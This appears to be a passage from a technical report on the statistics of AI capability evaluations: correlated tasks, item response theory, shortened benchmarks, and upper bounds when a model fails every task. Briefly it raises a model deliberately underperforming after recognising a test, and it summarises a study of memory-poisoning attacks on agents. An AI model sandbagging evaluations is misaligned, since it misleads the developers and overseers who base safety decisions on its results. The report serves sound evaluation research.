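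The ratio does not count independent tasks, because it can rise when an evaluator removes tasks. The 70 SWE-bench tasks with stable variance had a ratio of at least 13.6, compared with 7.9 for all 500. Sha and Zhao also chose 50 BigCodeBench tasks one at a time to make the ratio as high as possible, and reached 37.8, compared with 28.9 for all 1,140 tasks. Fifty completely unrelated tasks would give 37.7 with the same number of models.

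The most serious problem is that the participation ratio does not show how many independent chances a single model has to succeed. Two suites of 500 tasks can both have a ratio of about 8 for different reasons. Suppose the first has eight unrelated groups, each with about sixty copies of one task. The second has no copies, but every pair of tasks has a correlation of 0.35, purely because some models are better than others at everything. A model with a 5% chance of solving any given task has eight independent chances in the first suite, and it fails every task about 66% of the time. In the second suite, its results on all 500 tasks are independent once its ability is fixed, so the probability that it fails them all is less than one in a hundred billion.

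SWE-bench Verified is probably closer to the second suite than to the first, because its tasks are separate issues and agents clearly differ in overall ability. That judgement depends on knowing how people made the tasks, since the figure of 7.9 is the same for both suites.

### Shortened benchmarks and rare abilities

Researchers who want to make evaluation cheaper often conclude that a few tasks are enough to reproduce a benchmark's scores and rankings, though covering everything the benchmark tests takes many more. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks. On some widely used ones, including GSM8K, fewer than 20% of the questions give nearly the same results as the full set.

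Suppose that five of 500 tasks require an ability that the others don't. A random fifth of the tasks will include none of the five about a third of the time. Because the five tasks can shift a model's score by at most one percentage point, the ranking of models would hardly change, and an evaluator who checked only the ranking would not notice that the ability was no longer tested.

The number of tasks needed depends on which result the evaluator wants to preserve. Across 18 benchmarks for models that process images, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that half the questions were typically enough to reproduce the models' ranking, but predicting their scores accurately took over 90%. Models with similar scores are also harder to rank. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested methods that select as few as ten questions. With ten questions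 from MMLU-Pro, no method could correctly order two models less than 3.5 percentage points apart at least 80% of the time. Comparing closer models often took 250 questions, and with that many, choosing questions at random worked about as well as the more elaborate methods.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, predicted scores on material that a model had never attempted. They collected results from 65 models and repeatedly split them at random into 55 and ten. They used the 55 to fit a statistical model with one general ability and three more specific factors, and treated the other ten as new. After seeing a new model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions, the statistical model predicted its scores on 112 other sets of questions with an average error below 7 percentage points. The main analysis left out reasoning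 models. An error of this size is small enough for a general profile but too large to distinguish a model that solves 5% of a set of dangerous tasks from one that solves none.

Some studies require a partial run to cover every group of tasks in the benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results one task at a time to see when a partial run could settle which of two agents was better. The partial run had to include each group roughly in proportion, seldom contradict the full benchmark's result, and leave at most a quarter of comparisons undecided. AppWorld, where agents operate apps by writing code, needed 15% of its tasks. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and the smaller SWE-bench Lite did not meet the requirements even at 95%.

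Part of the 90% comes from the strict rule about repositories. When Huang required only one task from each repository of SWE-bench Lite, 75% of the tasks left few enough comparisons undecided. On tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, ignoring coverage and running the cheapest quarter of the tasks used only 11.5% of the full budget. But this always left some kind of task under-represented, and it wrongly rejected the better agent in four of the five comparisons where that agent led by more than 5 points.

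Shortened benchmarks are least reliable for models stronger than any before them. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods of estimating a model's full score on 19 benchmarks, allowing each method at most 50 results from a new model. When the new models resembled the old ones, combining a random sample with a regression on the old models' results gave 37% less error than averaging the sample. When the new models were the strongest and the old ones weaker, most methods did no better than the average. One method, which uses old results only to correct a random sample, kept a modest advantage. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) found a similar instability in choosing whole benchmarks. On Epoch AI's data, the best method changed with the date that separated old models from new ones.

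A method that selects tasks by differences between earlier models' results will leave out tasks that none of those models solved, because the results on those tasks are all the same. A shortened suite could then reproduce every earlier model's score exactly and still omit the tasks on which a new model would first show a dangerous ability.

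## Should differences in general ability be removed first?

Strong models pass most tasks and weak ones fail most, so results on two tasks can be correlated across models even when the tasks have nothing in common. Subtracting each agent's average score to correct for this raised the participation ratio of SWE-bench Verified from 7.9 to 30.8. Whether an evaluator should make this correction before counting tasks depends on what the count is for.

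Suppose a suite contains twelve unrelated, equally hard tasks. Half the models tested are weak and half are strong, and each model has the same chance of passing every task. If weak models pass 20% of the time and strong ones 80%, both rates are 0.3 from the mean of 0.5, so their variance is 0.09. Dividing this by p(1 − p) = 0.25, where p is the mean pass rate, gives a correlation of 0.36 between any two tasks.

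| Chance of a pass (weak, strong) | Correlation between tasks | Count from the design effect | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 40%, 60% | 0.04 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| 20%, 80% | 0.36 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 10%, 90% | 0.64 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The twelve tasks are the same in every row, but an evaluator could make the suite appear to shrink from twelve independent tasks to fewer than two by adding some very old and some very new models to the table.

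### Item response theory

Psychologists separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the person answering it by means of *item response theory* (IRT). In its simplest version, the Rasch model, each language model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty b on the same scale, with

chance of a pass = 1 / (1 + exp(b − θ)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. It passes 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 5% of the time if it is three units lower. A two-parameter version multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by the task's *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the task separates slightly weaker models from slightly stronger ones. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success, such as 25% on a question with four options. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang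 and colleagues (2025) fitted the three-parameter version to results from more than 3,000 models.

All three versions assume *local independence*, which means that once a model's ability is fixed, its result on one task does not change its chance of passing another. The probability of a pattern of passes and failures is then the product of the probabilities of the individual results. A fitting program looks for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed outcome matrix most probable.

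Local independence also affects how precisely a suite measures ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Efficiency* explains that in the Rasch model, a task provides information equal to P(1 − P), where P is the AI model's chance of passing the task. Under local independence, these amounts add up. Sixty tasks that an AI model passes half the time provide 60 × 0.25, or 15 units, so the standard error of its ability estimate is 1/√15, or 0.26. If it passes only 5% of the time, the sixty tasks provide 2.85 units and the standard error is 0.59. A suite that is far too hard for an AI model therefore measures its ability poorly, even if the tasks are independent.

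Tasks that no model has passed are a problem here, as they were for correlations. Their difficulty has no finite estimate, because the best-fitting value is infinite. Li and colleagues discarded tasks with almost no variation in results before fitting. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, report that standard methods are very sensitive to near-constant results. One widely used program failed to produce estimates for four of the six benchmarks they took from the Open LLM Leaderboard.

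### Correlating what ability does not explain

If local independence fails, some correlation remains after accounting for ability. This report calls this *residual dependence*, and psychometricians call it local dependence. *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) distinguishes two causes. The first is that the answer to one question constrains the answer to another. A person who can walk several miles can also walk one mile, and similarly, a method for Noisier CRC always solves Noisy CRC. The second is that a group of questions measures an additional ability that the rest of the test does not.

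Wendy Yen proposed the most common measure, Q3, in 1984. The evaluator subtracts the IRT model's predicted probability of a pass from each result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), then correlates these residuals between two tasks across all the AI models. In the example with success rates of 20% and 80%, a strong model gets a residual of 0.2 for a pass and −0.8 for a failure, and a weak model gets 0.8 and −0.2. For unrelated tasks, the residuals have a correlation of 0, although the raw results have a correlation of 0.36.

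When tasks are related as well, the two parts combine. If s is the share of each task's variance that comes from differences in ability, and both tasks have the same success rates, then

raw correlation = s + (1 − s) × residual correlation.

With s at 0.36 and a residual correlation of 0.5, the raw correlation is 0.68.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate ability from the same results, which biases Q3 downward. Under the Rasch model, the most probable ability is the one at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number, so each model's residuals add up to zero. If one residual is positive, the others must add up to a negative number. If the residuals of L tasks have variance v and average covariance c, the variance of their sum is Lv + L(L − 1)c. This has to be zero, so the average correlation c/v is −1/(L − 1), which is −0.09 for twelve tasks and −0.017 for sixty. *Table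 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items*, from the manual for the psychometric program Winsteps, cites Yen's suggestion to add 1/(L − 1) to each correlation.

For the same reason, the average residual correlation gives little information. Suppose the twelve tasks form three families of four, with a true residual correlation of 0.5 within families and 0 between them. An evaluator who removes ability by subtracting each model's average result will find a correlation of about 0.37 within families and −0.26 between them. The average is still −1/11, the same as for twelve unrelated tasks, so the evaluator can detect the families only by comparing the correlations of individual pairs.

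Researchers have used correlation thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7, most often 0.2, to decide which pairs stand out. Christensen and colleagues simulated tests with no residual dependence and found that no single threshold suits all cases. The largest correlation due to chance fell as the number of people rose and grew with the number of questions. They recommend comparing each correlation with the average correlation, and simulating data from the fitted model to see how large correlations can get by chance. Their smallest simulated group had 200 people, and many AI evaluations include fewer models than that. With 70 models, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so dozens of the 1,770 pairs in a suite of sixty unrelated tasks would exceed 0.2.

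*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) studies the separate criteria in rubrics for grading AI answers. It uses a variant of Q3 that estimates ability without the two criteria being compared. This removes the forced negative correlation between their residuals but introduces a positive one, because a model whose ability is estimated too low does better than predicted on both criteria. The paper therefore compares its results with simulated ones.

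### A term for each family

Evaluators who know the families in advance can include them in the IRT model. A *testlet* is a group of questions about a common passage or figure. As Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm*, explain, ordinary IRT overstates how precisely a test with testlets measures ability. Testlet models therefore add a term γ for each combination of person and testlet. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.models.testlet* (2026), part of a software library, has a version of the form

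log-odds of a pass = θ − b + γ.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a pass to the chance of a failure. For the capture-the-flag suite, γ would describe how much better or worse a model is at database attacks than its general ability suggests. It is the same for all ten variants of a template, and it varies between models and families with variance σ². Lu and colleagues interpret σ² as the amount of local dependence. If σ² is 0, the tasks in a family are independent once ability is known.

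Converting σ² into an intra-family correlation takes one more step. The formula is equivalent to saying that a model passes if θ − b + γ plus a random disturbance is above zero, where the disturbance follows a logistic distribution with variance π²/3, or 3.29. Two tasks in one family share γ but have separate disturbances. For models of equal ability, the correlation between these hidden quantities is

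σ² / (σ² + 3.29).

The correlation between actual passes and failures is lower, and it depends on how often the model passes. The last two columns below give it for models that would pass 50% or 5% of the tasks in a family where γ is zero.

| Variance σ² | Hidden correlation | Pass/fail correlation at 50% | Pass/fail correlation at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

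A weak model's results can therefore have a low correlation even when the family effect is strong. Differences in ability between models add further correlation. If the variance of ability and σ² are both 1, the hidden correlation across all models is 2/5.29, or 0.38, for tasks in the same family and 1/5.29, or 0.19, for tasks in different families.

Exam designers who generate questions from templates also want to know how hard a new variant will be without first trying it on students. Their models assign each template a typical difficulty and allow the difficulty of each variant to differ from it. The smaller these differences are, the more safely a designer can use an untested variant. Searches for hard variants of GSM-Symbolic templates suggest that the differences can be considerable for language models.

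IRT treats template difficulty as known, which affects the count of independent tasks. Suppose that template difficulties have a variance of 3, that σ² is 1, and that variants of a template are equally hard. For a model that passes half the time on a typical template, the residual correlation within families is 0.17, and sixty challenges from six templates count as 24 independent ones. But if the evaluator wants the model's average success rate over all the templates that the authors could have written, the uncertainty must also include the chance that these six were unusually hard or easy. The log-odds then have a variance of 4 between templates, the correlation is 0.39, and the sixty challenges count as 13. Using the residual correlation to calculate the error bar for this average would therefore make it too narrow.

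### The Omni-MATH estimates

An informal 2026 analysis applied these ideas to Omni-MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. It fitted a two-parameter IRT model to the results of 70 models on about 1,000 problems to examine how quickly the value of further problems declines. The design effect applies here with the whole benchmark as a single family. If all n problems are equally informative and their residuals have an average correlation of r, they count as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent problems, and never more than 1/r.

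| Estimate | Average residual correlation | Ceiling (1/r) | Worth of 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, mistaken bias correction | 0.0391 | 26 | 25 |
| Bias calibrated empirically | 0.0019 | 518 | 341 |
| Pairs weighted by information | 0.0013 | 746 | 428 |
| Growth of the design effect | 0.0008 | 1,263 | 558 |

(The last column is calculated from the ceilings.)

The author attributes the ceiling of 26 to a mistake in correcting Q3's bias. The correction depends on the number of problems, but the first attempt used the number of models, which gives 1/69 (0.0145) instead of about 1/999 (0.001). Fixing this mistake can't explain the whole increase from 26 to 518, because it would lower the first estimate only to about 0.026 and raise the ceiling to 39. Most of the increase must come from calibrating the bias empirically instead of using the formula.

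For the fourth estimate, the author measured the design effect for increasing numbers of problems, found that it grew in a nearly straight line, and calculated r from the slope. The formula predicts a straight line, so this result supports using it here. The estimated r of 0.0008 is still fragile, because it is smaller than the standard bias correction of 0.001 for a thousand problems. An error of 0.0005 in either direction would move the ceiling to about 770 or 3,300.

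Smaller samples gave very noisy estimates. The estimated r was 0.0029 with 50 problems (standard deviation 0.0030), 0.0016 with 100 (standard deviation 0.0030), and 0.0015 with 200 (standard deviation 0.0010). The standard deviation fell to about a fifth of the estimate only at 800 problems. The author concludes that a small set of problems can't yield a reliable value unless more models attempt it.

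This noise matters less for a small suite than for predictions about a larger one. If r were 0.0059, one standard deviation above the estimate from 50 problems, those 50 problems would be equivalent to 39 independent ones, compared with 50 if r were 0. For a benchmark of 1,000 problems, the same two values of r give 145 and 1,000.

The derivation also rests on three assumptions that the author doesn't believe. Two of them are that all problems are equally informative, which the author calls "completely false", and that the correlation between two problems' residuals is unrelated to how informative the problems are. The weighted estimate in the third row makes neither assumption and gives an r about a third lower.

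The remaining assumption is harder to fix. The formula requires the correlation between the errors of one model, but the data provide a correlation across 70 models. The author justifies the substitution by imagining a model that turns into a different one each time someone uses it. But a real model's γ for each family is fixed, so a model that is unusually bad at geometry will be bad at it in every run. The correlation across models describes the evaluator's uncertainty about γ before seeing any of the model's results. It is a reasonable guide only if the new model's strengths and weaknesses resemble those of the other 70.

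### Adjusting for size instead of ability

Some researchers adjust for a model's size, which they can look up without using its results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used scores from 4,395 models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), the reasoning puzzles on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. It was 0.93 between two subtasks that involve recalling the attributes of listed objects, and 0.11 between one about sports and one about tracing who is lying.

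Kearns then fitted a curve for each subtask that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count, and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell to 0.48. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, and its share of the variance from 62% to 49%, so differences in model size account for only part of what the subtasks have in common.

Much of the remaining average correlation of 0.48 probably still reflects general ability. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores on single subtasks, and models of equal size can differ greatly in the quality of their training. The 0.48 therefore does not mean that the puzzles are near-duplicates. If Kearns had subtracted each model's average score instead, the average correlation would have been close to −1/18, for the arithmetical reason given in Q3. Neither average measures how many of the subtasks repeat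 each other.

### Residual dependence on the Open LLM Leaderboard

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) looked for residual dependence at the level of single questions, using the same leaderboard's results for more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They compared six theories of how abilities are organised. In the simplest, one general ability explains all correlations. They prefer a *bifactor model*, in which each result depends on a general ability and on a separate ability specific to the benchmark. A testlet model is a special case of this. They fitted each theory to small random samples of questions from every benchmark and repeated this 400 times.

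Some pairs of questions remained correlated under all six theories, which also underestimated how closely questions from different benchmarks were related. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible theories could still fit well. Benchmark names are therefore a poor guide to which questions belong together.

Questions can have a residual correlation even if their content doesn't overlap. Hardy and colleagues show mathematically that any unmodelled trait that affects several questions produces one. For example, if some models ignore instructions about answer format, their failures will be correlated on all questions with a strict format. Hardy and colleagues warn that a large residual correlation shows that the statistical model is wrong about a pair of questions, but not that the questions are redundant. The distinction matters less for an inability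 claim. If a model fails twenty security tasks because it can't operate the terminal, it has failed for one reason, however different the tasks are.

Some of the dependence may also arise because many leaderboard entries are modified or merged versions of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues correct for this elsewhere in the paper, but not when they search for correlated pairs.

### When ability is known and when it is not

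An evaluator who has not yet tested a model needs the raw correlation. In the earlier example of twelve unrelated tasks, suppose a new model is equally likely to be weak (passing each task with 20% probability) or strong (80%). It will pass six tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9, compared with 1.7 if the results were independent. The chance that it fails all twelve is 3.4%, compared with about 0.02% under independence. A forecast based on correlations with ability removed would therefore be far too confident.

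Once the results are in, the same correlation is a poor reason to discount them. A weak model is four times as likely as a strong one to fail any given task (80% against 20%), so each failure quadruples the odds that the model is weak. Twelve failures multiply those odds by 4¹², or about 17 million. An evaluator who counted the twelve tasks as 2.4 independent tasks, because of their raw correlation of 0.36, would multiply the odds by only about 28. The tasks are correlated across models because they all measure ability, which is also why they are useful for estimating how able a model is.

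Residual dependence does weaken this evidence. If the twelve tasks were near-duplicates that a model always passes or fails together, twelve failures would multiply the odds by four, the same as one failure. Residual correlation is therefore the right measure of redundancy for a claim about a single model whose general ability is known.

Removing differences in general ability is difficult because it requires knowing each model's ability. A model that fails every task in a suite has no finite ability estimate from that suite, so the evaluator has to take one from other benchmarks. This assumes that the same ability governs both, which would be wrong if a developer had trained the model specifically to find software vulnerabilities, for example. What counts as general ability also depends on the tasks used to fit the IRT model. When they are all security tasks, the ability θ is skill at security,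 so the residuals exclude it. An IRT model fitted to many benchmarks at once would instead leave residual dependence among all the security tasks if some of the tested models are more skilled at security than others.

### Small averages and tight families

Even when residual correlation is the right measure, its average over all pairs can hide near-duplicates. A thousand problems form 499,500 pairs. Omni-MATH's average of 0.0008 could arise if every pair had a correlation of 0.0008, if fifty families of five problems had a correlation of 0.8 within each family and the other 750 problems were unrelated, or if a single family of 32 problems had a correlation of 0.8 and the rest were unrelated. All three cases give about the same precision when ability is measured on the whole benchmark. But if a claim depended on those 32 problems, perhaps because only they tested a certain skill, they would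 count as 32/(1 + 31 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent problems.

Many tasks can also belong to families of closely related tasks even when few pairs are related. A suite of 100 tasks has 4,950 pairs, and five families of five tasks account for only 50 of them. A quarter of the tasks could therefore belong to such families even if about 99% of the pairs were unrelated.

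## What can be concluded when a model fails every task?

An evaluator can't estimate ρ from the results of a model that fails all sixty capture-the-flag challenges, because every success rate is zero and the formula for ρ becomes 0/0. One success would hardly help. Survey statisticians estimate the design effect by comparing the spread of cluster averages with the spread expected from independent results. With one success, this estimate is 1.02 whichever task the model solves, so the tasks look independent. With two, it is about 2.1 if both come from the same template and 0.8 if they don't.

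The evaluator therefore has to assume a value of ρ or use one estimated from other models. The choice greatly affects the 95% upper bound on the model's average success rate, which is 4.9% if all sixty tasks are independent and 39% if each template counts only once.

### Two bounds from one correlation

Suppose the evaluator assumes that ρ is 0.5. The design effect is then 5.5 and the sixty tasks count as 10.9. The simplest method puts this number into the exact formula for zero successes:

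upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/10.9) = 24%.

A *beta-binomial model* describes the dependence directly. It assumes that the AI model has a separate success rate on each template, that these rates follow a beta distribution, and that variants of one template pass or fail independently at that template's rate. For an average success rate p, the two parameters of the beta distribution are p(1 − ρ)/ρ and (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. When ρ is 0.5, they are simply p and 1 − p, and the chance that all ten variants of a template fail is

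(1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3) … (1 − p/10).

The model succeeds on the first variant of a template with probability p. If it fails, the template is probably hard for this model, so its chance of success on the second variant is only p/2. After nine failures, the chance is p/10. When p is 16.3%, the model has a 0.607 chance of failing all ten variants of a template, and a 0.607⁶, or 5%, chance of failing all six templates. The upper bound on p is therefore about 16% instead of 24%.

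The two methods give different probabilities that a template produces no successes. Under the effective number, each template counts as 10.9/6, or 1.8, independent tasks. If p is 16.3%, that many tasks would all fail 72% of the time, compared with 61% in the beta-binomial model. The design effect depends on the variance of the average, and templates with high success rates contribute heavily to that variance. But a template with a low success rate can still produce one success in ten attempts, and the beta distribution includes many such templates.

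The sixty tasks would have to count as 16.8 independent tasks to give the same bound as the beta-binomial model. *An effective sample size for predicting plant disease incidence* calculates effective sample size in the same way, as the number of independent samples that would give the same chance of finding no disease as a beta-binomial model gives for the actual sample. The result usually lies between the number from the design effect and the actual sample size, as 16.8 does here.

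The beta distribution is itself an assumption, and sixty failures aren't enough to test it. With ρ still at 0.5, a model might solve 62% of variants on 39% of templates and none on the rest. It would then average 24% and have a 5% chance of failing all six templates. A model that solved every variant on 4.6% of templates and 4.4% of variants on the others would have the same 5% chance but average 9%. No other distribution with this ρ gives a bound above 24% or below 9%.

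| ρ | Bound from the effective number | Beta-binomial bound | Lowest and highest bound for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 7% | 5% to 8% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 11% | 7% to 16% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 16% | 9% to 24% |
| 0.7 | 31% | 23% | 13% to 31% |
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 39% |

The effective number gives a bound close to the highest possible one because, when families are large and successes rare, it gives the right bound for a model that can solve some templates and cannot solve the others. That pattern is plausible for security challenges, where a solver who doesn't know the trick may have no chance. Epidemiologists face a similar pattern because many villages or herds contain no infected individuals. *Sample Size Calculations for Disease Freedom and Prevalence Estimation Surveys* (Johnson, Branscum and Gardner, 2006) uses a model that explicitly allows for such clusters.

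### The dispute over the exact interval

Kaur advises against putting an effective number into the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval. An effective number reflects only variance, and Kaur adds that it is usually a fraction, while the interval requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends calculating the exact interval from the actual counts and reporting a second bound that models the dependence.

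The objection to fractions matters little when there are no successes, because 1 − 0.05^(1/n) has a sensible value for any positive n. The objection about variance is correct, but in this example the substitution gives a more cautious bound than the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends. Kaur also allows generalized estimating equations, a regression method for clustered data, but this method estimates dependence from the deviations in the data, so it can't produce a bound after sixty failures.

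Survey statisticians have made the substitution for decades. Graubard and Korn proposed it in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (1998) for rare outcomes such as HIV infection in a national health survey. In limited simulations, their intervals contained the true value more often than intervals based on a normal distribution. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, the manual for a widely used statistical program, gives the formulas. By default, the program also reduces the effective number when there are few clusters, because the variance is then hard to estimate. With six templates, this would lower the effective number from 10.9 to 6.6 and raise the bound from 24% to 36%. The reduction has no clear purpose, however, if the evaluator has assumed ρ instead of estimating it.

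Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, tested the substitution much more thoroughly. They simulated 648 combinations of sample size, cluster size, correlation and true proportion, and drew 10,000 samples for each. When samples were clustered and the design effect came from the usual estimate, all the intervals they tested contained the true value too rarely. Most of the error came from uncertainty about the effective number, and the intervals improved when they used a statistical model to get a steadier estimate. But they set aside every sample with an estimated variance of zero, which includes every sample without a success. They also tested no correlation above 0.25 and no cluster with more than seven members, so their results don't cover the sixty-task example.

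The US National Center for Health Statistics uses Graubard and Korn's method in its publications. According to Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, the effective sample size is undefined when nobody in the sample has the condition, and analysts should use the actual sample size instead. The agency's program for calculating these intervals, by Martin, does the same. For sixty failures, the program's two-sided 95% interval would run from 0 to 6.0%, the same as for sixty unrelated tasks.

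An official at the agency has to review any estimate with zero events or fewer than eight degrees of freedom (clusters minus strata) before publication. The example would need a review for both reasons, because six templates in one stratum have only five degrees of freedom. The agency also normally suppresses a proportion with an effective sample size below 30. The result of sixty failures would not be suppressed, because the actual sample size of 60 replaces the effective sample size of 10.9. An evaluator who followed the survey rules without the review would therefore remove the correction for related tasks just when an inability claim depends on it.

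Other survey software gives no answer. The manual for *svyciprop*, a function in the statistical language R, warns that none of its methods works when the observed proportion is exactly 0 or 1. Survey practice thus offers no tested method for this case. Substituting an effective number based on an assumed ρ is still defensible, but it goes beyond the survey rules.

### When every task needs the same step

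All these bounds treat the six templates as separate trials, which is wrong if a single obstacle can block every task. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the model can do a step that every task needs, such as connecting to a remote server. If it can, it passes each task 10% of the time. Its average success rate is then 7%, and the chance of sixty failures is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9⁶⁰ = 30%.

If sixty independent tasks had the same average success rate, the chance of failing all of them would be 0.93⁶⁰, or 1.3%. Nearly all of the 30% comes from the possibility that the model can't do the shared step. Adding tasks doesn't reduce that possibility, so the chance of total failure would still be 30% with six hundred tasks. At this average success rate, failing every task in the suite is no stronger evidence than failing 16.6 independent tasks (ln 0.3 / ln 0.93), however long the suite is.

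A low correlation can hide this problem. The variance of the success rate is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1², or 0.0021, and dividing by 0.07 × 0.93 gives a correlation of only 0.03 between any two tasks. An evaluator who knew this value exactly and treated the whole suite as one family would get an effective number of 20.7 and expect total failure 22% of the time. The beta-binomial model gives about 9%. Both are well below the true 30%, and the beta-binomial figure is further off, so that model is not always safer or more accurate.

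Suppose the evaluator initially thinks the model is equally likely to have the hidden 10% success rate just described or to be unable to solve any task. Sixty failures lower the probability of the hidden skill from 50% to 23%. If the tasks were independent and had the same average difficulty, sixty failures would lower it to 1.3%.

How worrying this is depends on whether an attacker would face the same obstacle. If the step exists only in the test, or if a person could easily do it for the model, the attacker would be working with a model that succeeds 10% of the time. If the attack requires the step and no one can do it for the model, the failures reflect a real limitation.

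The evaluator can answer much of the question by reading the logs. If the model completed the shared step in every task, the chance that a model with a 10% success rate would fail all sixty drops to 0.9⁶⁰, or about 1 in 560. The same calculation applies if the evaluator completes the shared step for the model and starts it from there.

A poorly designed agent program can block every task in the same way, so the failures aren't independent. Trials also aren't independent when evaluators revise their approach after each failure. If an expert sends a hundred probes, each based on the answers to earlier ones, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over.

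The same calculation applies to deliberate underperformance. The 30% could be the chance that the model recognises the evaluation and fails on purpose. In that case, completing a technical step for the model would not help, and neither would adding tasks that it also recognises as tests.

### Borrowing a correlation

An evaluator can estimate ρ from other models that solve some but not all of the tasks. For each of these reference models, the evaluator calculates the success rate on every template, subtracts the part of the variance in these rates that is due to chance, and compares the remainder with p(1 − p). The hard part is finding reference models whose successes cluster the way the tested model's would.

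Developers make inability claims mostly about their newest systems, so weaker models are often the only reference models available. But if the newest model fails every task, weaker ones usually do too. The few that solve an occasional task can give a low ρ even if the templates differ greatly, because correlations between passes and failures shrink at low success rates, as they do in the testlet model. The bounds in the example concern average success rates of roughly 10% to 30%, so a reference model in that range would be most suitable.

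Stronger models solve enough tasks to give a better estimate of ρ, but their ρ could be higher than the tested model's. A model that has mastered database attacks will probably pass all ten variants of that template, whereas a model just beginning to acquire the skill might pass two. When stronger models appear, evaluators can run them on the old suite to check the ρ they assumed.

A third option is to train a copy of the tested model on similar security tasks until it begins to succeed, or to give the original hints. The copy has an advantage over an unrelated model because it shares most of the original's strengths and weaknesses. But training might raise the correlation if practice on one kind of attack improves success on all variants of one template together, or lower it if broad practice makes success rates more even across templates.

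Tasks that no reference model solves are a problem for all three options. Their correlation with other tasks is undefined, but within one model's results they have a success rate of zero, and the evaluator must decide whether to include it. Suppose a reference model solves 60% of the variants on each of four templates and none on the other two. Across the four solved templates, ρ is 0. Across all six, the average success rate is 40%, the variance between templates is 0.08, and ρ is 0.08/0.24, or 0.33. Dropping the unsolved templates would make the suite look free of clustering, although those templates best support an inability claim.

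Six templates are also too few to estimate ρ precisely. If the true ρ is 0.5, a standard approximation for normally distributed scores gives a standard error of about 0.18 for an estimate from one reference model. Adding reference models reduces this error only partly, because they all attempt the same six templates.

For these reasons, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single value. Variants of mathematics problems had correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.7, but nobody has shown that security challenges have similar correlations. For sixty failures, correlations in that range give a bound of 11% to 23% under the beta-binomial model and 16% to 31% under the least favourable distribution.

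The evaluator can also avoid ρ by treating each template as one trial, which succeeds if the model solves at least one of its ten variants. If all six trials fail, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the share of templates on which a trial would succeed is below 39%. The model's average success rate can't be higher than this share, so it has the same upper bound. The bound is valid for any ρ and any distribution of success rates, provided that the six templates are an independent sample and no shared step blocks them all.

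Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied attacks that plant instructions in an AI agent's memory, and whether the agent's log shows it retrieving them. In one condition, none of the 141 successful attacks left a record of this retrieval in the log. The upper limit for the share that would leave one is 2.7% if the attacks are treated as independent, but 30% if only the nine groups they came from are counted. Leong considers the 2.7% figure unsupported by the study's design and calls the result directional.

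The same study accidentally included duplicate tasks. Leong had planned 36 scenarios that differed partly in a similarity setting, but an audit found that the program never passed this setting to the function that created the attack, so only 12 scenarios were distinct. No assumption about ρ would have revealed the duplicates, but they could be found without any model results by comparing the generated attacks.

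### From sixty failures to a safety case

Kaur uses a *likelihood ratio* to measure how much sixty failures should change a developer's beliefs about the risk, which an upper bound does not show. The ratio is the probability of the result if the risk is high divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. In most of Kaur's examples, the acceptable success rate is half the high one. For sixty independent tasks and success rates of 10% and 5%, the ratio is (0.90/0.95)⁶⁰, or 0.039, so failing every task multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by 26. In the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.5, the same failures multiply those odds by only 2.5.

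Kaur derives the required factor from how harmful each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the odds are even before the test, the evidence has to shift them by a factor of 100. This takes 86 independent tasks at rates of 10% and 5%. With ten variants per template and ρ = 0.5, it takes 31 templates, or 310 tasks, which is far more than the six templates in the example.

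Kaur recommends that evaluators also run a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the capability, to measure how often their procedure detects it. This avoids much of the uncertainty about ρ. Suppose developers had twenty unrelated models with the dangerous capability, and each solved at least one of the sixty tasks. By the zero-event formula, the chance that such a model fails all sixty is below 14%, with 95% confidence. This limit already accounts for any similarity or shared steps among the tasks, because the reference models were tested on the same tasks.

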